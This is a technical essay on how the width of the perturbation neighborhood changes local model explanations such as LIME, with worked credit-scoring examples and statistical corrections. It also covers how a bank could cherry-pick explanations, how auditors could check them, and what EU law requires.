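SiZer's map plots location against bandwidth, which works for a single feature. Statisticians have extended it to two-dimensional data, but nobody can draw a grid of locations for 20 features. When we explain one prediction, the location is fixed, so the map can show features against widths instead. *The Jensen Effect and Functional Single Index Models* (2019), a partial precedent, follows one averaged quantity over a range of smoothing levels and sets the threshold to limit the chance of any false positive across those levels.

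With several features, blurring can also create a sign that was not there before. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² − 0.01x₁.

At x₂ = 0, the gradient for x₁ is −0.01 whatever the value of x₁. At width σ the slope is σ² − 0.01, which is positive once σ exceeds 0.1. The positive slope comes entirely from other values of x₂. If x₁ were the only feature and its gradient were negative everywhere, the slope would be negative at every width, because an average of negative slopes is negative.

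*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) uses scale space differently. It blurs the picture and computes the classifier's gradients on the blurred versions, so "scale" means distance across the picture, not the size of a change in a pixel's value. The theory guarantees that blurring adds no artifacts to the picture, but a network trained on sharp pictures may still respond oddly to blurred ones.

The lack of noise changes what gray means. In SiZer, gray means that the sign of the slope can't be determined from the data, and collecting more data may be impossible. When the model is deterministic, the only random error in an explanation comes from the sampled copies, and a user can always draw more. At σ = 0.29 in the example, the slope of x₁ is 0.024. C-LIME's standard error is about 0.030 with 1,000 copies, so a typical run would leave the point gray. With 10,000 copies, the standard error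 is below 0.010, and an ordinary 95% interval centered on the slope would be entirely positive.

With enough copies, almost every point on the map becomes significant, however small its slope. A better rule for explanations would color a point only if the whole interval for its slope lies beyond the smallest slope that matters to the user. This rule would be a change to SiZer. The darker gray could mark widths where LIME's effective sample size is too small, or where the neighborhood contains hardly any real cases.

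### Searching many widths

Someone who tries many widths can report whichever gives the most convenient result. Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping*, show that choosing a bandwidth this way makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. If a researcher fixes the bandwidth in advance, a 95% interval covers its target 95% of the time. If the researcher looks at a range of bandwidths first, the chosen interval may cover its target less often, even when the search for a good bandwidth is honest.

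They replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier, chosen so that the intervals at all bandwidths in the range cover their targets together 95% of the time. The multiplier depends only on the type of fit, the kernel and the ratio of the largest bandwidth to the smallest. For a simple local average with a uniform kernel and a ratio of 3, it is about 2.6, and keeping 1.96 would reduce the joint coverage to about 80%. With a triangular kernel, it is about 2.25, and keeping 1.96 would give joint coverage of about 91%. The multiplier is typically between 2.2 and 2.8, and it grows very slowly once the ratio exceeds 5.

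Correcting for a search over bandwidths can change a study's conclusion. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalyzed a study of Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty program, and found that the significance of its results was sensitive to the search. The conclusions of two other studies they reanalyzed held up.

We can't copy these multipliers for explanations. The theorem assumes that outcomes vary randomly even at the point of interest, and a deterministic model's outputs don't. The published values are also for the height of a curve, and slopes need different ones. A simple substitute is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error equally among all the intervals. Two features at five widths give ten intervals and a multiplier of 2.81. Keeping the intervals as short as they would be with 1.96 then takes about twice as many copies.

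The correction deals only with sampling error. It makes the intervals cover the target at each width, but the target can differ from one width to another. In the example, the slope of x₁ is 0.82 at σ = 0.1 and −0.43 at σ = 0.5. A bank that preferred one sign could publish the slope at the width that gives it, with a properly corrected interval, and drawing more copies would only narrow that interval.

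The correction helps separate the effect of the width from sampling error. If the corrected intervals at two widths do not overlap, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend a similar check on whether the bias is negligible.

### Averaging over widths

Some methods combine explanations into one because a long list is harder to read. SpectralLens, from Mehrpanah and colleagues, averages squared gradients over all widths from 0 to 1. In their deletion test on ImageNet, it outperformed an optimized σ but not a simple fixed rule. It also requires backpropagation at many noise levels.

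The average also obscures the change of sign. In the example, SpectralLens ranks x₁ well ahead of x₂, with attributions of 1.14 and 0.16. Readers can't tell from these numbers that the slope of x₁ is positive at some widths and negative at others, or that x₂ has the larger slope at widths around 0.3.

The average of the unsquared slopes has a sign, but that sign depends on the range of widths. The average slope for x₁ is −0.12 over widths from 0 to 1 and 0.59 over widths from 0 to 0.3. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that unsquared attributions from different settings can cancel each other out, which is one reason they square them.

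Mehrpanah and colleagues' second method, ArgLens, records the width at which each pixel's averaged squared gradient is largest. They take a small width to mean that the pixel's contribution comes from high-frequency variation and is sensitive to noise. In two example pictures, ArgLens assigned a lower frequency to a nose and an eye than to the rest of the head, and they suggest that these features are more stable for the model.

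This interpretation fails for a simple wave. For f = sin(kx), the averaged squared gradient is

k²[1 + cos(2kx) exp(−2k²σ²)]/2.

This is largest at a width of zero if cos(2kx) is positive, and at the greatest width allowed if cos(2kx) is negative. ArgLens therefore depends on where x lies on the wave, and not directly on how fast the wave oscillates. In the two-feature example, the peak for x₁ is at the widest setting, which would count as evidence of robustness even though the slope of x₁ changes sign. x₂ has no peak because its gradient is the same everywhere.

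LINEX, the method in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), also combines several neighborhoods into one explanation. The paper illustrates it with a function of two variables in which one class lies between two regions of another. Near the class boundaries, LIME's attributions differ considerably between kernel widths of 1 and 2, while LINEX's stay stable because it picks the smaller attribution where the function changes quickly. A reader who sees only LINEX's attribution can't tell that the function is changing quickly there.

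### Regions where an explanation holds

Another approach is to keep the explanation fixed and measure how far from x it stays accurate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around x in which the explanation g meets a fidelity requirement at every point. They define fidelity at a point z as

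1 − |f(z) − g(z)|

and require at least 0.75 in their main experiments. The half-width w of the box is how far each feature may move in either direction.

The algorithm queries the model at points in a candidate box. It then tries a larger box if every point meets the requirement, or a smaller one if any point fails. The simplest version spreads the points uniformly, while the adaptive version concentrates them where fidelity is worst.

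Sampling can miss points where fidelity is low, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose that 0.1% of a region has fidelity close to the worst value in the box. The bound for uniform sampling then gives at least a 63% chance of finding such a point with 1,000 queries, and more than 99.99% with 10,000. In practice that percentage is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues have to estimate it from the same samples. With few samples, the method can certify too large a box. In a test with ten features and a correct half-width of 0.1, the adaptive version with ten queries per region returned 0.142 on average.

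LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's, but this does not make LIME better in general. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at x, whereas LIME may fit less well there but stay accurate further away. For one applicant in HELOC, a credit data set with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own values, so LIME had no trust region, although SHAP had one.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested whether explanations are more alike inside a region than outside it. For 22 cases from HELOC, they compared the certified LIME explanation with LIME explanations of other cases. On average, the five most important features overlapped by 85% for cases inside the region and by 77% for random cases outside it. The cases inside are presumably closer to the explained case, so some of this difference may come from distance. A comparison with equally distant cases outside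 the region would have separated the effect of distance from that of the region.

The fidelity requirement affects the answer much as the width does. The two-feature example shows this with lines through the origin fitted at σ = 0.1 and σ = 1. If we allow an error of 0.25, the σ = 0.1 line holds up to a half-width of 0.40 and the σ = 1 line up to 0.20. If we allow 0.30, the σ = 0.1 line holds up to 0.42 and the σ = 1 line holds everywhere. Slightly loosening the requirement therefore reverses which line seems to hold more widely.

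At an error of 0.25, both lines are certified up to 0.20, although they give x₁ opposite signs. A constant would also pass, because the model's output changes by less than 0.25 from its value at the origin. A trust region is therefore more informative when reported with how much the prediction varies inside it. Günther and colleagues' result on informative gradients requires a different guarantee, a limit on how much the gradient changes within the region.

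### Effects of a stated step

Someone who wants to know what happens if savings rise by $5,000 doesn't need a slope at all. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend computing the change directly:

forward marginal effect = f(x₁ + h, x₂, …) − f(x₁, x₂, …).

The user chooses the step h, in the feature's own units, to suit the question, and can change several features at once. The method uses no kernel or random sampling. It is also useful for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a large enough step crosses some of the jumps in the forest's predictions.

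A forward effect describes the two ends of the step but not the path between them. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure. They draw a straight line between the two predictions and calculate

NLM = 1 − ∫(f − line)² / ∫(f − mean of f)²

along the path. This is like R² for the step. A value of 1 means that the prediction changes in a straight line, and a negative value means that the line fits worse than a constant. Scholbeck, Heumann and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, provide an R package that computes both numbers.

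In the example, let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in an applicant's savings and debt from their present values, in units of $10,000. Let f be the change in a risk score.

| Extra savings | Change in risk score | NLM |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.09 | 1.00 |
| $2,500 | +0.16 | 0.76 |
| $5,000 | −0.07 | −4.2 |
| $10,000 | −0.79 | 0.50 |

Saving an extra $5,000 slightly lowers the applicant's risk score, but saving only half that amount raises it. The NLM of −4.2 indicates that the effect of the full step can't be scaled down to estimate the effect of a smaller one.

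A step of h and a Gaussian width of σ are different things, even when both are in dollars. The forward effect of savings changes sign at a step of $4,560, while C-LIME's slope does so at a width of $2,960. Adding 2x₁² to the model would change every forward effect but none of the slopes.

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest that a user could also search for the largest step with an NLM of at least 0.9. In the example, the NLM falls below 0.9 at about $2,100 but is above it again for every step of $60,000 or more, so there is no largest step. A user would have to search instead for the smallest step at which the NLM falls below 0.9.

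Large steps can also end outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on one feature ranging from −5 to 5 and computed the effect of a step of 1. The effects became irregular for starting points above 4, where the step ends outside the data. They recommend shortening the step in such cases.

### A worked report

Suppose the applicant has $5,000 in savings and $40,000 in debt. At each of five widths, C-LIME draws 1,000 fresh copies of the applicant, adding independent Gaussian noise to both features. The table gives the slopes in score points per $10,000, with Bonferroni-corrected 95% intervals. These slopes are the exact values C-LIME is meant to estimate, and the estimates from a real run would scatter around them.

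| Width | Savings | Debt | R² | Copies with negative savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.98 | 0% |
| $2,000 | 0.41 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% |
| $3,000 | −0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.38 | 5% |
| $5,000 | −0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.66 | 16% |
| $10,000 | −0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.90 | 31% |

The report would then state the ranges over which each sign and rank holds:

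- **Sign of savings:** positive below $2,960 and negative above it. With 1,000 copies, the sign is uncertain between about $2,700 and $3,200.
- **Sign of debt:** positive at every width.
- **Rank:** savings has the larger slope, ignoring sign, below $2,020 and above $4,650. Debt has the larger slope in between.

These boundaries come from the formula. For a real model, one would have to find them by testing more widths between those in the table. At $2,000 and $5,000, the intervals for savings and debt overlap, so 1,000 copies are too few to determine their order. Separating the intervals would take about 5,400 copies at $5,000 and about 130,000 at $2,000, where the two slopes are almost equal. This would hardly be worth the effort at $2,000, so the report can call the two features tied there.

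The widest setting has a high R², but the last column of the table shows that almost a third of its copies describe applicants with negative savings, which may be impossible in the bank's data.

Explanations at all five widths take 5,000 predictions in total, as many as the Python package LIME uses by default to explain one prediction on tabular data. Computing the forward effect of the applicant's $5,000 step takes only two more predictions, and computing the NLM takes a few dozen more along the path of that step.

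Some of these items come from published recommendations, and others are inferences from the methods above.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| Definition of the neighborhood and perturbation distribution | published: *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) |
| Units of the feature | published for steps: Scholbeck and colleagues; inferred for widths |
| Number of copies at each width | inferred |
| Sampling error, corrected for the number of intervals | adapted from SiZer and Armstrong and Kolesár |
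| R² in the neighborhood | published: *Context-Adaptive Inference*; inferred for several widths |
| Share of impossible copies | inferred from the advice in *Context-Adaptive Inference* to report any constraints that keep copies realistic |
| Range of widths for each sign | adapted from SiZer |
| Range of widths for each rank | inferred |
| Forward effect and NLM | published: Scholbeck and colleagues |

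## Checking explanations and their widths from outside

A bank that sends an applicant only one slope from the report above chooses which one to send. It can say that extra savings raise the predicted risk if it uses a width of $1,000, or that they lower it if it uses $10,000. Both statements are true of the model, so an outside auditor can't detect a misleading choice by looking for false statements. The auditor has to check whether the slope is correct at the bank's width and whether the bank chose that width to get that answer.

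### Choosing an explanation for its content

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When a developer is looking for a bug, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation available. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

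According to Bordt and colleagues, such a bank can choose the explanation algorithm, its parameters (including LIME's bandwidth), the reference data that some methods compare a case with, and the model itself. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for the two models. On the German credit data, with a common black-box model, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite decision.

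They are more hopeful about the bandwidth, and cite work that they think chooses it in a principled way. But selectors such as OptiLIME and AutoLIME still require the user to choose a setting, and a provider can tune that setting as easily as the bandwidth itself.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that if an algorithm returns different explanations on different runs, a provider can rerun it, without changing any settings, until a convenient one appears. In the savings example, this works only near the width where the sign changes. At $2,900, where the slope is barely positive, each run of 1,000 copies has about a 21% chance of returning a negative slope, so five runs have about a 70% chance of returning at least one. With more copies per run, rerunning stops being useful.

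Cherry-picked explanations may look no worse than others. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) starts from the set of explanations that a stated procedure allows and a utility function that ranks them by how well they suit the provider. An auditor's ability to detect cherry-picking was very limited, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary counterfactuals already vary so much in standard quality scores, such as closeness to the original case, that this variation often hides the effect of deliberate selection.

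Quality scores probably wouldn't expose a convenient width either, because R² is high at both $1,000 and $10,000. But a width is a single number, so an auditor who can rerun the explanation can try the whole range of widths and see what other explanations the bank could have reported.

### Auditing from past decisions

An auditor might not be able to rerun anything. For example, a group of applicants, or a charity acting for them, might pool the decisions and explanations the bank has sent out. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves how many cases such an auditor needs.

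They treat a local explanation as a region R around x together with a simple classifier g, which stands in for the model f inside that region. Both f and g answer yes or no. For SmoothGrad, R is a ball and g is linear. If z is a new case drawn from the real data, then

local loss = Pr[g(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in R],

local mass = Pr[z is in R].

The local loss is how often the explanation gets the decision wrong for real cases in its region R, and the local mass is the share of real cases that R contains. Shrinking R to the point x brings the loss to zero, but the explanation then covers no other case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat the mass as a property of the explanation, not a mark of quality, and do not say what it should be.

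The auditor sets an acceptable local loss γ, say 10%, and wants to know what share of the explanations reach or exceed it. The auditor can't choose the cases, but receives n drawn at random, along with the model's decision on each and the region and classifier that explain each decision.

To test one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall in its region. If λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation, finding even one such case can take about 1/λ cases. Pooling weak evidence from many regions might require fewer. If the regions don't overlap, n cases contain on the order of n²λ pairs that share a region, so the first pairs appear after about 1/√λ cases, which is only 1,000 when λ is one in a million.

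The lower bound rules out this shortcut in the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which fewer than m cases in a region carry no information about the loss, where m is of order 1/ε and ε is the precision the auditor wants. Groups of m cases first appear when n is of order λ^(−(1−1/m)), which accounts for the exponent in their result. An auditor who has no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1−c₁ε))

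cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, will give an inaccurate answer with probability at least one third for some model and some set of explanations. For small ε, the number of cases needed is therefore almost inversely proportional to λ.

The theorem holds for almost any data with a continuous feature, and for explanations as simple as "the answer is yes everywhere in this box". In the proof, the explanations don't depend on the model, and the auditor still can't tell how well they fit. But the model is a constructed worst case. A smoother model might be easier to audit, but the theorem does not show by how much.

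There is also an upper bound. The auditor splits the cases in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other. Up to constants and logarithms, this needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the relative error allowed in γ and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final share. If every region holds at least 1% of the data, and γ and ε₁ are both 10%, the second term is one million. Fewer cases may be enough in practice, but large regions do not guarantee a cheap audit.

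### How little data a local region holds

Suppose that 20 features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. A box that covers half the range of every feature contains only 0.5²⁰ of the data, or about one case in a million, even though it hardly seems local. To hold 1% of the data, the box would have to cover 79% of every range.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which a linear explanation does even worse. The data lie on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii, and the model classifies points on the inner and outer spheres as positive and points on the middle one as negative. In a large ball around a case on the outer sphere, the spheres curve too much for any flat boundary to separate them. With d features, any linear classifier either gets at least one sixth of the cases in its ball wrong, or its ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

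| Features | Data in a box of side 0.5 | Side of a box that holds 1% | Largest local mass in the sphere example, if the loss is below 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.10 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.40 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.63 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.79 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

These data sets are artificial, and the gaps between the spheres depend on d in a way that makes the theorem work. Real features are usually correlated, so real cases occupy a smaller part of the space and the local mass can be much higher. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions must be tiny because of how the heatmaps look, but they don't measure the regions. Lee and colleagues found that no two of their digits shared a linear region, which also suggests that the regions are tiny.

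A Gaussian neighborhood has no edge, so its local mass depends on where we draw the boundary. A natural choice is σ√d, the typical distance between a case and its noisy copy. With 20 independent, normally distributed and standardized features and a width of 0.5, that distance is 2.2. Only about one in a million other cases lies that close to a randomly chosen applicant. For an applicant who is average on every feature, the share is about 3 in 10,000. People with unusual circumstances would therefore be the hardest to protect with this kind of audit.

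Narrowing the width lowers the mass and, for a smooth model, tends to lower the loss. A bank that wanted to escape such an audit could publish very narrow explanations, which would also look accurate.

### Auditing with chosen queries

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, and leave open what kind. Permission to query it is enough to remove the dependence on local mass. The auditor draws fresh points inside the published region and compares f with g on each, so it no longer matters how few real cases fall there. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed error rate after n queries is off by t or more is at most

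2 exp(−2nt²).

To estimate the error rate within a margin of t = 0.05 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 738 queries. A margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. To hold the 0.05 margin for 100 explanations at once, the auditor needs 1,659 queries for each. If f and g agree on all 738 points, the error rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. When the model returns a score, the auditor can count a disagreement whenever f and g differ by more than a stated amount.

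The calculation requires the bank to publish both the region and the distribution of points within it. In the savings-and-debt model, suppose we use a line fitted at a width of $1,000 to predict whether a random change in both features would raise or lower the risk score. The line gets the direction wrong about 2% of the time for Gaussian changes of width $1,000, but more than 60% of the time for Gaussian changes of width $10,000. The explanation therefore has no single error rate unless the bank declares a width.

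A low error rate doesn't show that the bank chose its width well, either. The line fitted at $10,000 is wrong about 12% of the time at its own width. An auditor who accepts errors of up to 15% would pass both lines, although they give savings opposite signs.

The error rate on the auditor's own points also differs slightly in meaning from the local loss, which counts only real cases, whereas some of the auditor's points may describe applicants who can't exist. Bordt and colleagues note that a provider can alter a model's output for points away from the data without changing how it classifies real people. A bank could therefore make its model follow the explanation closely where there are no real applicants, which would lower the audited error rate. The auditor can guard against this by also checking the real cases in the region, but there may be very few.

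Bordt and colleagues object more fundamentally that once an examiner can query the model, the explanations are useless, and the examiner should test the model directly with data of their own choosing. That seems right for detecting discrimination. But someone still has to check the explanation the bank gives an applicant, because the applicant has only that explanation and may spend a year saving because of a slope that has a different sign for larger changes.

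With access to the source code, the examiner can see which width the bank used and whether the software works properly. But Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare the result with, so the examiner can't tell from the code whether the bank should have used that width.

### A procedure for auditing the width

These results suggest the following procedure for an auditor who can query the model.

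1. **Fix the width in advance.** Before sending out explanations, the bank gives the auditor the width in each feature's units, the perturbation distribution, the number of copies and a reason for the width.
2. **Confirm the model.** The auditor replays past decisions to make sure that the model under test is the one that made them.
3. **Repeat the explanation.** The auditor picks explanations at random and reruns them at the declared width with fresh copies. Both runs have sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of one run.
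4. **Try other widths.** The auditor compares the signs and ranks at several widths with the ranges in the bank's report.
5. **Test fidelity.** The auditor measures the error rate in the declared neighborhood, using the query counts above.
6. **Look for real cases.** The auditor counts the past applicants in the neighborhood and compares f with g on them.

Checking one explanation takes about 5,700 queries, with 1,000 copies at each of five widths and another 738 queries for fidelity. By the same inequality, 185 explanations are enough to estimate the share that fail a given check to within ten percentage points, so the whole audit takes about 1.1 million queries. That is a small job for a credit model that scores a table of applicants, but it is expensive if the model's provider charges for each answer.

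If the bank fixes the width in advance, it can't use $1,000 for one applicant and $10,000 for the next to get the slope it prefers, but it can still try many widths privately and commit to the one that suits it best overall. So the bank should also give a reason for its choice, such as the size of a change that applicants can realistically make. The auditor has to judge that reason, because no error rate measures whether it is a good one.

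A bank could commit to a rule for selecting the width instead of a specific width, but this makes the audit harder. OptiLIME's score can peak at two widths where the explanation's slopes have opposite signs, so rerunning the search might contradict the original result even if both searches were run honestly.

Theorems support only some parts of this proposed procedure. It would need a trial with real lenders to show how often reported ranges fail and whether auditors agree on what counts as a good reason for a width. The bank could also respond by changing its model instead of its width. The two diabetes models suggest this is feasible, and none of the six steps would detect it.

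### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what this means. The Court addressed the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company had turned down a customer based on an automated credit check. It ruled that such a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

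The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is closer to the forward effect of a stated step than to a slope. But the ruling does not specify the size of the change or mention a neighborhood, so a company could choose the step as freely as it now chooses a width. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, so an authority may see settings that the applicant does not.

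The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must significantly affect them and be based on a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The organization that uses the system, such as the bank, must provide the explanation. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the equivalent right in the privacy law may limit this one's practical effect.

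According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the instructions that the system's supplier gives the bank must include, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output, and the information users need to interpret that output. Neither article mentions a neighborhood, a width or any particular explanation method. One could argue that a slope is not "clear and meaningful" without its width, but the text doesn't settle the point.

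Articles 86 and 13 take effect on different dates. The right to an explanation starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 13 to December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have the same later dates, so it is unclear how useful Article 86 will be before then.

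The amended Act also leaves out most high-risk systems already in use before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank that installed its credit model in 2026 and never changed it might never come under either article. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Technical standards could be more specific. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on explainability, is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create this presumption.
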